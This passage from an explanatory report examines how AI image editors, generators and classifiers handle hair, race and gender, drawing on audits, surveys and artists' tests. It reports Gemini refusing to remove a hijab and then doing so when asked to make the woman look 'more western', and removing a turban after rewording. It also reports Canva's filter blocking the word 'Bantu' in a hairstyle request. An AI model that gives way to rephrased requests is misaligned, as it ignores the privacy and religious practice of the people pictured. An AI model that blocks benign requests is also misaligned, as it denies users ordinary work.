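Two AI models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, compared each edited portrait with the original. They scored skin tone from 1 (much darker) to 5 (much lighter), with 3 meaning no change, and race from 1 (same) to 5 (completely changed). Skin became lighter in 62–71% of the pictures, depending on the editor. The rate was 72–75% for Indian and Black portraits, 54% for East Asian and 44% for White. The race score was 3 or more, meaning at least an ambiguous change, in 14% of edits to Indian portraits and 1% of edits to White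 portraits.

| Edits with a race change | FLUX.2-dev | Step1X-Edit | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 18.5% | 14.2% | 8.8% |
| Black | 16.7% | 15.1% | 6.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.1% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| White | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

The skin-tone score shows whether an edit lightened or darkened the skin, which a count of over-edits does not. An editor that damaged faces at random would darken skin about as often as it lightened it. The race score doesn't record which group a face moved towards, but a drift towards White faces would explain why White portraits hardly ever changed race. Seo and colleagues interpret their results the same way, but caution that they don't identify the cause.

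The overall lightening rate is probably too high because of how the researchers rounded scores. When the two AI judges differed by one point, they averaged the judges' scores and rounded halves up. If one judge saw no change, the picture counted as lighter when the other saw slightly lighter skin, but as unchanged when the other saw slightly darker skin.

Human raters also saw skin lightening, but only about a third as much as the AI judges did. Thirty people rated a sample that included 500 of these pictures, with three people rating each one. Their average skin-tone scores were about 3.2 for all three editors, while the AI judges gave the same pictures 3.5 to 3.6. The human scores also differed significantly between portraits of different racial groups, so the evidence for a disparity doesn't come from the AI judges alone, although it is based on just 12 portraits per race.

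The researchers also tested a remedy on FLUX.2-dev, putting a description of the person's skin, face and hair before each instruction. This made the editor less successful at the requested change. Race-change scores reportedly fell by 1.48 points for Black portraits and 0.06 for White ones, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The reductions average about 0.87 points across the seven races, yet the editor's average score was only 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could fall by at most 0.62. The figures could be right if they come from selected cases with larger changes.

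The audit mainly records changes to hair as unintended side effects. When an editor presented a Black woman in her thirties as a senior executive, her skin went from deep brown to medium tan and her hair texture changed. A Middle Eastern woman in her forties, edited to look like a fashion model, was given lighter hair. In an earlier case, described in the OECD's *AI Image Generator Alters Asian Student's Race in Headshot, Exposing Racial Bias* (2023), a student who asked for a better headshot received one with lighter skin and a different apparent race.

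Some current editors lighten skin when the instruction concerns something else, so a hair experiment needs a control. These results don't show that a hair word moves a face towards a group. A researcher would also have to change the scoring, because Seo and colleagues told the AI judges to consider hair texture when assessing facial features, and hair when assessing gender. If an editor changed coils to straight hair as asked, a judge following those instructions might report a change of race for that reason alone.

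### Uncovering a woman's hair

On 1 October 2026, the *Guardian* published a test by its reporter Johana Bhuiyan, who asked four chatbots to remove the hijab, a headscarf that covers the hair, from an AI-generated picture of a woman. As background, Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the far-right National Rally, had posted an altered picture of a real Muslim woman with her hair and arms exposed. It was unclear what software Odoul had used, if any.

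ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab. Gemini first refused, citing the need for consent from the person pictured, but produced a picture of her without the hijab when asked to make her look more "western". Claude has no image editor, but responded that it would not make such a change anyway.

SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) recounts that when the *Guardian* also tested other clothing, ChatGPT removed a Sikh man's turban and a Catholic nun's habit. Gemini also removed the habit, and it removed the turban after the request was reworded. ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove a woman's dress, and ChatGPT explained that doing so would expose her body. Grok had described taking off the hijab as "a relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". ChatGPT acknowledged only later in the conversation that exposing the hair of a woman who wears a hijab could violate her privacy or religious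 practice.

Most of these results concern which requests an editor will carry out. Over-editing means changing something the user didn't mention, so removing a hijab on request doesn't count, however objectionable the request. Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* describes tests in which hijabs were removed without any request to do so.

Gemini's response to "western" is closer to an association between hair and a group, because the word names no garment or hairstyle, yet Gemini uncovered the woman's hair. As with the short hair in Shi and colleagues' experiment, the effect runs from a group to hair, so it doesn't show that a word for uncovered hair would make a face look more Western. It is also a single exchange, and Gemini had just been asked to remove the hijab. If that request was still part of the conversation, Gemini may have taken "western" as a repeat of it. Generating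 several portraits, each in a new conversation, and comparing "more western" with a control such as "more formal" would show whether the word alone is enough to remove the hijab.

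## Image classifiers and human raters also infer gender and race from hair

Anyone auditing the prompt "a person with long hair" has to decide which pictures show women. According to Wan and colleagues, most studies of bias in image generators classify the people in the pictures, and several use CLIP. Classifiers learn gender from photographs in which most people with long hair are women, so they may treat long hair as evidence that someone is a woman, which would make the audit circular. Suppose a generator draws the same androgynous face twice, once with long hair and once with a buzz cut. If the classifier labels the first a woman and the second a man, the audit will wrongly find that the hair words changed the person's gender, when they changed only the hair. The same can happen with race if a classifier relies on an afro or locs.

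Some classifiers are very accurate on generated faces overall. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three on faces whose intended gender and race were known. CLIP and a classifier trained on the FairFace photographs identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time and race 95–96% of the time. DeepFace identified gender correctly 93% of the time and race 88% of the time. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports perfect gender labels from CLIP and FairFace, but found that CLIP performed poorly on race.

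These averages don't rule out the circularity. A generator prompted with "woman" will usually draw hair typical of women, so a classifier could score 99% on such pictures while relying heavily on hair. Testing it on pictures of women with buzz cuts and men with long hair would reveal that reliance.

### Errors by hair length

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues investigated why commercial classifiers mislabelled darker-skinned women more often than other people. They ran IBM's Watson classifier on 1,204 photographs of members of parliament from three European and three African countries, and sorted the women by hand into short-haired and long-haired groups.

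| Women Watson labelled correctly | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 75% | 92% |
| Lighter skin | 90% | 99.5% |

Of the 33 darker-skinned women counted as misclassified, 29 had short hair. About 24 would have had short hair even if hair length made no difference, because 72% of all the darker-skinned women did. The figures are also not quite consistent, since an accuracy of 75% on roughly 150 short-haired women implies about 38 errors, not 29.

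Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that hair length did not explain the gap between darker- and lighter-skinned women. They trained other classifiers on faces cropped so tightly that no hair was visible, and the gap remained. In one version, accuracy was 66% for darker-skinned women and 81% for lighter-skinned women. This shows that a racial gap can arise without hair, but hair may still have affected Watson's results when it was visible.

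A better test changes the hair and keeps everything else the same. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used a face generator to make 1,000 sets of eight portraits. Each set covered every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. The generator sometimes changed more than they intended, so they had five people rate each portrait on every attribute and used those ratings as the correct answers. They then dropped unrealistic and ambiguous faces and those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 portraits.

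In tests of two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace, errors were more common for women with shorter hair, while skin tone made no consistent difference. Hair length hardly affected errors on men, but the generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which probably made him easier to classify.

The raters and the classifiers were given the same pictures, hair included, so an error in this experiment means that a classifier's label differed from the raters' judgment. The errors suggest that short hair influenced the classifiers more than it influenced the raters.

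The two studies also defined short hair differently. Balakrishnan and colleagues described almost none of the lighter-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs as short-haired, whereas Muthukumar and colleagues put 46% in that group. Error rates for "short hair" are hard to compare unless researchers publish their definitions.

*Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) gives examples from FairFace, a classifier that many audits of image generators use. The researchers changed its predictions by editing a few faces. When they shortened one person's hair, the classifier predicted "male" with moderate confidence, even after they added makeup. Removing most of the facial hair from the same face changed the prediction to "female". These examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that changing the hair can be enough to reverse the label.

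### Classifiers that label the hair itself

An auditor may also use a classifier to check whether a picture contains the requested hairstyle, but the classifier's hairstyle label can depend on gender. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the CelebA labels and mapped which parts of each picture most influenced the result. For "male", the eyes, eyebrows and mouth mattered most and the nose and hair slightly less, so hair was only part of the evidence for gender.

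They then measured how closely the map for each other label matched the map for "male". After scaling two maps, *A* and *B*, so that the values in each add up to 1, they calculated

score = Σ *AᵢBᵢ* / Σ ((*Aᵢ* + *Bᵢ*) / 2)²

where *i* runs over the positions in the picture. The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap.

Blond hair scored 0.72 and wavy hair 0.65, although the two labels correlate with gender about equally strongly. When the researchers weakened that correlation in the training pictures, the score for wavy hair fell, but the one for blond hair hardly changed. They suspect that an unlabeled feature links blond hair to gender. Hair length is an obvious candidate, since CelebA doesn't label it.

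Moustaches scored 0.90, and 0.94 in pictures of people not labelled male, so on a woman's portrait the moustache classifier relied on nearly the same regions as the gender classifier. An auditor who used the moustache classifier to check whether a generator had drawn a moustache on a woman might get an answer that partly reflected her gender. But the maps show only which regions a classifier uses, and two classifiers can use different details of the same mouth.

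Facial-hair detectors can also make more mistakes on one racial group than on another. Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) reported this as a side result in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*. They combined commercial services from Microsoft and Amazon and checked the results by eye. The combined detector wrongly found facial hair on 68 of 100 clean-shaven African-American men and 19 of 100 clean-shaven Caucasian men. Counting beards by race with such a tool would show a difference even if none existed.

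They mainly studied face recognition, which decides whether two pictures show the same person and tends to make more mistakes on women. They removed pictures of people who were bald or had facial hair, then paired women with men whose hair covered nearly the same part of the picture. ArcFace, a widely used recognition network, scores how similar two faces are. After this matching, the gap between the sexes in its scores for pictures of different people shrank by 75% for African Americans and 24% for Caucasians.

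Bhatta and colleagues found that such a network gives two bald men a higher similarity score than a bald man and a man with hair. In the similarity scores that AlDahoul and colleagues used to measure homogenization, a high score for a group may therefore partly reflect similar hair. That is still homogenization, but of a different kind from giving everyone the same facial features.

### How the errors distort a count

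Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, labelled 6,000 generated pictures by hand and compared seven automatic gender detectors with those labels. FairFace was right about 98.69% of the men and 88.26% of the women. The effect on a count follows from

measured share of women = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

where *p* is the share of women that human raters would find, *a* is the fraction of women the classifier labels correctly, and *f* is the fraction of men it labels as women. If half the people are women, FairFace would report

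0.5 × 0.8826 + 0.5 × 0.0131 = 0.448

or about 45%. If the error rates were the same for every hairstyle, this would lower all the counts but rarely change which hairstyle had the most women. The comparison fails when the error rates depend on the hair.

The next table is for a hypothetical generator that draws equal numbers of women and men for both "short hair" and "long hair". It uses Watson's accuracy on darker-skinned women. The error rates for men are invented because the parliamentary photographs included no long-haired men.

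| Prompt | Actual share of women | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled as women | Measured share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 50% | 75% | 1% | 38% |
| Long hair | 50% | 92% | 10% | 51% |

The audit would show a 13-point effect of hair length on gender when there was none. SCALEX's CLIP check was right 96% of the time overall, but it could still hide an error of this kind.

An auditor who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation:

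*p* = (measured share − *f*) / (*a* − *f*)

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) presents a statistical correction for classifier errors. In one test on generated faces, the correction reduced the error in the measured gender balance from 4.98% to 0.62%.

The correction needs separate error rates for short and long hair. With the rates in the table, the formula returns 50% for both prompts. With their averages, 83.5% for *a* and 5.5% for *f*, it returns 42% for short hair and 58% for long hair. The false gap grows from 13 points to 17, so correcting with average error rates can be worse than not correcting.

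### What human raters see

People also infer race from hair. In 2001, the psychologists Otto MacLin and Roy Malpass showed Hispanic participants faces designed to look ambiguous between Hispanic and Black. Each face appeared with hair typical of one group or the other, and participants tended to classify it by the hair. They also recognized the faces with Hispanic hair better afterwards, as people usually do with faces from their own group. Hair probably has less influence when faces are less ambiguous.

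Muthukumar and colleagues cite earlier perception research as evidence that people also readily associate certain hairstyles and facial hair with men or women.

A generated face has only a perceived gender, so whether raters are wrong to rely on hair depends on the purpose of the audit. Their answers are useful for learning what gender users will perceive in portraits generated from "a person with a buzz cut", because the hair will influence users too. The same answers may be misleading if the audit is meant to test whether "buzz cut" also changed the jaw, skin or eyes.

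The two people who labelled pictures for Lyu and colleagues agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't rule out reliance on hair, because two raters who both relied on it would also agree closely.

### Models that judge the person

Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, can be used to guess someone's job or salary. In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models (Student Abstract)*, Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026) gave five small open models photographs of faces and a list of 32 occupations, and had the models explain their choices.

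The evidence about hair comes from one face with dreadlocks. Three of the five models answered "musician"; two cited the dreadlocks, and the third cited a "distinctive hairstyle" reminiscent of rock musicians. A fourth model answered "artist" because of the long hair, and the fifth "photographer" because of the picture's style. One of the models also cited the person's open mouth as a sign of singing. Desai and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned a stereotype linking Black people and certain hairstyles with music, but one face can't show how often that happens.

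The explanations are weak evidence too. One model's explanation was a smile both when it labeled a man an engineer and when it labeled a woman a homemaker, so something missing from the explanations probably led to the different labels. Replacing the dreadlocks with another hairstyle and running the models again would be a better test.

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* did the reverse, changing the face and trying to keep everything else the same. The researchers used Google's Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each of 48 photographs of people in six occupations, one for every combination of five races and two genders. When models had to pick the higher earner from two versions, they often chose White men and passed over Black women. The clothes and background were the same in both versions, so they are unlikely to explain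 these choices.

Hair is harder to rule out as an explanation because the editing instructions allowed the hairstyle to change if the new face needed it, and the researchers acknowledge that some edits affected hair. Pixels inside the face region changed over six times as much as those outside it, but that comparison averages over the whole background, so a new haircut might not show up in it. GPT-4o identified the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the pictures the researchers checked, but those pictures also showed the hair. If the female versions tended to have longer hair, part of the apparent effect of a woman's face could come from her hair.

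If several faces were each combined with several hairstyles, researchers could measure the effect of hair by comparing different hairstyles on the same face, and the effect of the face by comparing different faces with the same hairstyle.

### Eight portraits and three AI tools

In a small test in 2025, the organizational psychologist Janice Gassam Asare tried varying only the hair in AI-generated portraits. She published it under the name janicejnice as *I Tested AI on Different Black Hairstyles. The Results Surprised Me*. ChatGPT drew portraits of a Black woman with long straight hair, a big afro, long braids or a very short afro, and of a white woman with long blonde hair, a pixie cut, long curls or a bob. Asare ran the portraits through image-analysis tools from Clarifai and Amazon, and asked Claude which pictures of each woman looked most professional and most intelligent.

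Some results fit the idea that AI tools penalize Black hairstyles. All three tools rated the Black woman most professional with straight hair. Braids were her only style to receive no intelligence-related tags from Clarifai and Amazon. They also received lower happiness ratings than straight hair or the big afro.

Other results were unexpected. The big afro received more neutral or positive tags than the braids. Claude rated the braids positively and chose the very short afro as the most intelligent-looking. It also rated the white woman's curls lower, describing them as less structured.

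The face-matching results are mixed as well. Amazon's tool gave a similarity of 0% between portraits of the Black woman with a big afro and a short one. It gave the same score for the white woman with long blonde hair and with a bob, although Asare also writes that the tool matched the long-haired portrait with all three of the woman's other styles. Because the tool failed to match portraits of each woman, the test doesn't support Asare's suggestion that Black women face more of these errors. The portraits could also have caused the failures, since ChatGPT may have changed the face when it redrew the hair.

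Eight pictures can establish very little, because each style appears only once on each woman and any accidental difference in expression or lighting can affect the result. If hair had no effect, braids would still come last on any given measure one time in four. With several measures and three tools, some pattern was likely to appear by chance. The agreement on straight hair is the most interesting result, but all three tools rated the same portrait, so a slightly more confident expression could have influenced them all. A convincing test would need dozens of faces, several portraits of each face with each hairstyle, and repeated runs.

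### Making an audit less circular

The most direct safeguard is to hide the hair before anyone labels the face. The mask should have the same shape in every picture, because one that follows the outline of the hair reveals its length. An auditor can then compare labels for the full and masked pictures. Suppose 90% of the people drawn for "a person with long hair" are labeled as women in the full pictures and 60% in the masked ones. That 30-point difference depends on seeing the hair. If 50% of the people drawn for plain "a person" are labeled as women behind the same mask, the 10-point difference between the two masked sets suggests that mentioning long hair changed the faces too.

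Masking has drawbacks. The classifiers that Muthukumar and colleagues trained on cropped faces still made more errors on darker-skinned women, so an auditor needs to test accuracy again on masked pictures. A mask can't hide a beard without hiding the jaw, and makeup and jewellery also give clues to gender. For example, the generator that Balakrishnan and colleagues used tended to add earrings when it turned darker-skinned men into women.

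Several people should label each picture. One group should see the full portraits and another only the versions with the hair masked, because someone who has already seen a buzz cut may remember it. Publishing the individual votes preserves disagreements that a majority label would hide.

Raters need an "unclear" option as well. Lyu and colleagues could not assign a gender to 12.48% of their pictures, often because the face was hidden or the picture showed several people. The unclear pictures should stay in the results. If raters label 40 of 100 people as women, 45 as men and 15 as unclear, the share of women lies between 40% and 55%.

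Automatically labeling gender as unclear, or discarding unclear pictures, can add errors. When Lyu and colleagues tested a version of CLIP with an "uncertain gender" option, it correctly classified 96% of the men but only 37% of the women. In their study of bias amplification, Seshadri and colleagues used another method, which drops pictures when CLIP's confidence is below 90%. This method discarded 81% of the usable pictures and overstated one generator's gender bias by 27%. In a hair audit, the discarded pictures could include many of the long-haired men and short-haired women, who are the best evidence against a stereotype.

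Finally, auditors should report the classifier's errors separately for each hairstyle, using pictures that people have labelled. If the generator draws too few women with buzz cuts to test the classifier, auditors can generate more with the prompt "a woman with a buzz cut", though naming the gender may make the faces more feminine than usual. One hundred such pictures would be enough to detect a serious problem. If the classifier labelled 75 of them correctly, the margin of error would be about eight or nine percentage points. Detecting smaller differences between hairstyles would take several hundred pictures of each.

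## Reports from artists, users and surveys on named Black hairstyles

CelebA's 40 labels include wavy hair and goatees but no braids, locs or afros, so auditors can't use a classifier trained on those labels to check whether a picture shows box braids. People who wear box braids can recognize them, and most of the evidence on named Black hairstyles comes from users who noticed a mistake and wrote about it, along with one survey that was still recruiting in 2026.

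A request for a named style can fail in four ways.

| Failure | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Wrong style | A different hairstyle, such as loose plaits instead of cornrows |
| Changed person | Someone with lighter skin or other features the user didn't ask for |
| Refusal | An error message instead of a picture |
| Narrow variety | Acceptable pictures that all show the same version of the style |

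Suppose a user sends 100 requests for a very dark-skinned woman with Bantu knots. The program blocks 10 of them and produces 90 pictures. Of these, 60 show Bantu knots, but in 15 of those 60 the woman's skin is too light. An audit that checked only the hair in the pictures would report 67% accuracy, although the user got what they asked for in only 45 of 100 requests. Neither number measures variety, since all 45 women could have the same six knots in the same places.

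### Blonde braids on dark-skinned twins

In 2022, the artist and education researcher Minne Atairu used Midjourney V4, a commercial generator, to try to make studio portraits of twins with "blue-black" or "plum-black" skin and blonde braids. In *Visual Supplement for Blonde Braids Study (2022)*, she describes getting fraternal twins with rolled, permed or silky hair. In some pairs both twins had caramel skin, and in others one had caramel skin and the other chocolate. In *Portraits of Mami Wata* (2023), she writes that "a substantial number" of the pictures showed caramel-skinned twins, but she gives no count.

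Midjourney therefore got both the hairstyle and the person wrong. Atairu had specified the complexion, so a demographic default can't explain that error.

In *Minne Atairu on Shaping Our Own Image* (Bauman, 2025), Atairu points out that to people who wear braids, "blonde" refers to the colour of the extensions woven into their hair, whatever its natural colour. Midjourney tended to make the natural hair blonde too. Atairu thinks it then reproduced the texture and appearance of the people who most often have blonde hair in its training pictures. That would explain both the silky hair and the lighter skin.

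She is more specific in Teachers College, Columbia University's *AI Algorithms and Black Misrepresentation*, where she says that Midjourney could apply blonde braids only when it drew one twin darker and the other lighter. A count of braids by skin tone would be better evidence of a link between the two than the lighter skin alone.

### Did "blonde" lighten the skin?

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how a hair word could outweigh a skin word. In an invented dataset, people with lighter skin outnumber very dark-skinned people 20 to 1 and are five times as likely to have blonde braids. Among people with blonde braids, the odds of very dark skin are then 1/20 × 1/5, or 1 to 100. The word "plum-black" raises those odds by an amount that depends on how much more often captions use it for very dark-skinned people than for everyone else.

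| Use of "plum-black" for very dark-skinned people, relative to others | Very dark skin, no hairstyle in prompt | Very dark skin, "blonde braids" in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times as often | 71% | 33% |
| 5 times as often | 20% | 5% |

In the first row, the hair words cause most of the lightening. In the second, the generator has barely learned the skin word, so four out of five portraits would be too light even if the prompt never mentioned hair. The second case is plausible because captions rarely describe skin as "plum-black", and "plum" usually means a fruit or a shade of purple.

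Atairu's results fit both rows. She reports no control prompt, such as one for the same twins with black braids or with no hairstyle specified. A pair with one lighter and one darker twin could even result from how Midjourney drew two people together. The study also covers only one model, so it can't show whether other generators of the time behaved the same way.

Some of Atairu's other pictures offer a rough comparison. Aperture's *How Can Synthetic Images Render Blackness* describes her *Cornrow Studies* (2024), Midjourney portraits of dark-skinned women with blue and pink cornrows. If the problem was with "blonde" in particular, blue and pink should cause less trouble, because neither is a natural hair colour associated with White people. But a newer version of Midjourney might also have handled blonde braids better. *Portrait of Mami Wata* (2023), also made from a text prompt, shows a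 Black goddess with platinum braids, so the combination was at least possible. Atairu selected these works as art, so they don't show how often such prompts succeed.

On 11 November 2023 she searched LAION-5B for "Blonde Braids" and "Blonde Box Braids" to look for a cause, and gathered more than 10,000 pictures. By her account, caramel-skinned Black women and White women were overrepresented and very dark-skinned women underrepresented, though she gives no figures. Caramel skin was also common in Midjourney's output.

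The search tool could have produced some of that pattern. It used CLIP to rank pictures by how well they matched the query, and Atairu notes that many of the captions didn't contain her search words. If CLIP associates "blonde" with light skin, it will rank a light-skinned woman above a dark-skinned woman with identical braids. The results would then show a larger share of light-skinned women than the dataset does.

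People also use "blonde braids" to describe a fair-haired White woman's plaits, so White women belong in the results for that query. Very dark-skinned women may be scarce throughout LAION-5B, whatever their hair. Counting only captions that contain the exact words would remove CLIP's influence, and the same count for "black braids" would provide a baseline.

Even a perfect count of the images in LAION-5B would not show what Midjourney was trained on. Atairu and Aperture both describe the dataset as Midjourney's training data, but Midjourney is a closed product, so outsiders can't check this. Atairu also connects the results to workplaces that have treated blonde hair on Black women as unnatural. This treatment may have affected which photographs exist, but her search can't test that.

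### Styles the generators don't know by name

In one of her first Midjourney prompts, Atairu asked for a Black woman wearing box braids, and she has kept checking whether the braids look like ones she would wear. She told Teachers College, Columbia University, that as the pictures have become more photorealistic, she has been able to identify where the generator fails to represent braids. In some of the *Cornrow Studies*, the cornrows rest on top of the head instead of being braided into the hair, according to Aperture. One woman has a shaved head with sea-blue braids swirling over it like a glued-on hairpiece.

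By August 2025, Atairu was working with Google's Imagen 3. She told Bauman that it distinguished more clearly between blonde extensions and blonde hair, but still couldn't generate specific braid styles from their names alone. A prompt for butterfly braids tended to produce generic ones. When she capitalized "box braids", Imagen often drew a grid over the hair. To get a particular style, she had to describe its design, which she compared to asking for a green house by explaining how to mix blue and yellow.

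An experienced user can work around the problem in this way, but Atairu doubts that her own hair braider would want to. Atairu also teaches in Harlem, and she worries about a classroom where every student has to generate a portrait. A Black student who wants box braids may need many more attempts than classmates, and a teacher could mistake the generator's failure for poor prompting.

Blanca Burch, an AI researcher at Spelman College, a historically Black women's college, had a similar problem with the pineapple, a style she often wears that gathers natural curls high on the head. When she asked for "a Black woman with a pineapple hairstyle", the AI put a real pineapple on the woman's head or turned her hair green, according to The Hub News' *This Spelman Researcher Is Teaching AI How to Actually Understand Black Hair*. The real pineapple, like Imagen's grid, looks like a literal reading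 of the style's name. Both suggest that the models were trained on too few pictures connecting these names with hair, or had not learned the connection well.

### "In the Context of Curls"

Burch is now studying such errors more systematically. According to Spelman College's *How Spelman's AI Innovation Scholar is Shaping an Inclusive Tech Future* (2025), she leads a student team investigating gaps in the data behind commercial models. AfroTech reports that for her project "In the Context of Curls", she generated more than 600 images with Adobe Firefly, DALL-E, Ideogram and Midjourney, then chose 20 to 40 for each survey. Participants say which hairstyle they think each image shows, and a separate section covers hair texture. Burch counts an image as accurate if 51% of participants agree with the AI's depiction.

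Black Enterprise's *Spelman Innovator Works To Train AI 'In The Context Of Curls'* describes a project that gathers feedback from Black women. The innovator hopes to have at least 200 participants by the end of 2026.

Burch has already reported that the generators could manage box braids but were "a little shaky" on lemonade braids, which are cornrows swept to one side. They also struggled to distinguish locs from faux locs, which use added hair to imitate them, and from butterfly locs, a looped and deliberately untidy kind of faux loc. Gee NY's *Spelman Scholar Exposes AI's Blind Spot in Representing Black Women's Hairstyles* also reports confusion among twists, Fulani braids and cornrows, and calls the findings consistent. These are Burch's own observations, and she doesn't appear to have published survey results or error rates for the four generators.

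How strict the 51% rule is depends on what participants were asked, and reports differ on this. AfroTech says they named the hairstyle, while Gee NY says they judged whether a label was accurate. If 200 people answered yes or no at random, an image would have a 42% chance of passing. If they chose at random from five hairstyles, about 20% would pick the intended one, so 51% choosing it would be strong evidence that the image resembled that style.

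The number of people who judge each image also matters. Covering 600 images at 20 to 40 per survey would take 15 to 30 surveys. If 200 participants took one survey each, only about 7 to 13 people would judge each image, and a single vote could decide the result. Even if all 200 judged the same image, 51% agreement would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

A bare majority is also a low standard for accuracy. If 51% of participants see butterfly locs and 49% see twists, the image passes, just as it would if everyone had recognized the locs. But an accurate picture of lemonade braids could fail because many participants don't know the name. Some might answer "cornrows", which would also be correct.

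Mixing in real photographs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the participants. If they recognized 70% of real lemonade braids and 55% of generated ones, the generators would account for about 15 points of the error, and the difficulty of naming the style would account for the rest. A table of requested styles against perceived ones would be more informative than a pass mark because it would show whether a generator turns locs into twists or into something unrecognizable.

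### Canva and the word "Bantu"

In June 2023, the diversity consultant Adriele Parker asked the design program Canva for an image of a Black woman with Bantu knots. *Canva's AI Image Tool Flags Black Hairstyle As Unsafe* (People of Color in Tech, 2023) reports that the program displayed the warning "Bantu may result in unsafe or offensive content."

Canva's warning doesn't show how well Stable Diffusion, the model its image tool used, could draw Bantu knots. Black Enterprise's *Canva Faces Backlash For Listing Black Hairstyle As An 'Unsafe' Search Result* quotes the company's description of two automated checks, one for terms in the prompt and one for the finished images. The warning was about a specific word, so it almost certainly came from the prompt check. "Bantu" is the name of a large family of African languages and their speakers. Officials in apartheid South Africa also used it as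 a racial label, which many people find offensive. The word could have been put on a blocklist because of that history, but Canva didn't say.

Canva apologized for "any inconvenience" and said it had an automated moderation system. Parker called this a canned response that still implied a natural hairstyle might be unsafe. Joel Kalmanowicz, who worked on trust and safety at the company, then wrote that Canva had fixed the problem.

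When People of Color in Tech tried the same request, Canva produced three images but replaced the fourth with the message "Some results look unsafe. Rephrase and try again." The outlet concluded that the problem persisted, but the different wording suggests that Canva had unblocked the word and that the image check had now rejected a picture. On 16 June, two days after the article appeared, Canva told the outlet that it had looked further into the tool and made a fix.

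Another user had searched Canva's photo library for the same hairstyle and found pictures of a noose among the results. That was a failure of image search, not of the generator.

An auditor who looked only at finished pictures would miss Parker's case, and would see three images from the outlet's retest with no sign that a fourth was missing. Auditors should count refusals separately and record the exact message, because a blocked word and a rejected picture need different fixes.

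### One kind of braid, or many

Narrow variety is harder to detect than a wrong style because each picture may look fine by itself. Imagen's generic braids, for example, might satisfy someone who asked only for "braids", but a user who tried several style names and kept getting the same hairstyle would notice the problem.

The evidence on this failure is informal and mixed. A writer for Towards AI tested generators with descriptions of women and found that they made hairstyles uniform and often omitted or replaced braids. By contrast, the University of Maryland's *UMD Researcher Works to Analyze and Reduce Stereotypes of Black Girls* reports that ChatGPT gave Black girls a culturally appropriate range of natural hairstyles, although the pictures contained other stereotypes. The Maryland researchers ran four rounds of image generation and refined their prompts after each one, so a user who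 stopped after a single prompt might see less variety.

### The foil perm and newer models

The clearest recent success with a named hairstyle involves an East Asian style, the "foil perm", named for the foil that stylists wrap around the hair to set it. *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a June 2026 review with its own tests, shows that Nano Banana gave a bald man this perm and left his face largely unchanged. The model had to create all the hair, and the tight curls it drew suited the shape of his head without a visible join. The researchers credit the model with knowledge of regional styles.

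The edit avoided all the failures that a single picture can reveal, which suggests that at least some current models can handle tight curls and culturally specific hairstyle names. But the researchers judged only one picture, and they judged it themselves. The starting portrait also supplied the man's face and skin tone, which Atairu's prompt had to establish from words alone. The bald head may have helped too, because the model had no existing hair to remove or imitate.

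Braids could also be harder for image models to draw than curls, because a cornrow has to follow a continuous path along the scalp and stay clear of its neighbours, while a patch of curls can look right even if no individual strand is accurate. The same review found that image models often reproduce the look of a structured design but get its connections wrong. GPT-Image-2, for instance, drew a polished metro map but left one of the four lines out of the station that all four were supposed to share. Whether image models make the same kind of error with braids is untested.

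Research on three-dimensional hair gives some support to Atairu's view that missing data is a large part of the problem. *DiffLocks* (Rosu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) aimed to reconstruct a person's hair in 3D from one picture, and earlier methods had struggled with afros. The two public datasets that the researchers describe contained only 343 and 10 hairstyles. They made 75 basic styles by hand, used software to vary them into 40,000, and trained a diffusion model on the result. The model could reconstruct afro-like hair from a single image, which they report as a first.

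Besides using more data, the model handled individual strands instead of a few guide strands, and its training rewarded matching how sharply each strand curved. The researchers found that for tightly coiled hair, the right curvature matters more visually than the exact position of every point. A text-to-image generator works differently, but the example suggests that developers may need to change what training rewards as well as add pictures of textured hair.

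No systematic 2026 test of braids or locs on a current generator appears to have been published. Burch's project may be the closest, but the generators AfroTech lists include DALL-E, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer image models. A review by Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*, may help explain the shortage. It covered 91 empirical papers published between 2021 and 2025, including 18 on text-to-image models. Many of the 91 reduced Blackness to skin tone or dialect, and only four involved Black communities in working out what they needed from generative AI. People who wear braids or locs are the most likely to notice when a generator confuses butterfly locs with twists.

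## When an association between hair and a group counts as bias

A generator that draws twists when asked for butterfly locs has made a mistake. It is harder to say what is wrong when it draws a Black person every time someone asks for "a person with a curly afro", because most people with afros are Black. Whether that is bias depends on what researchers compare the pictures with, which they often don't state.

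### Four standards

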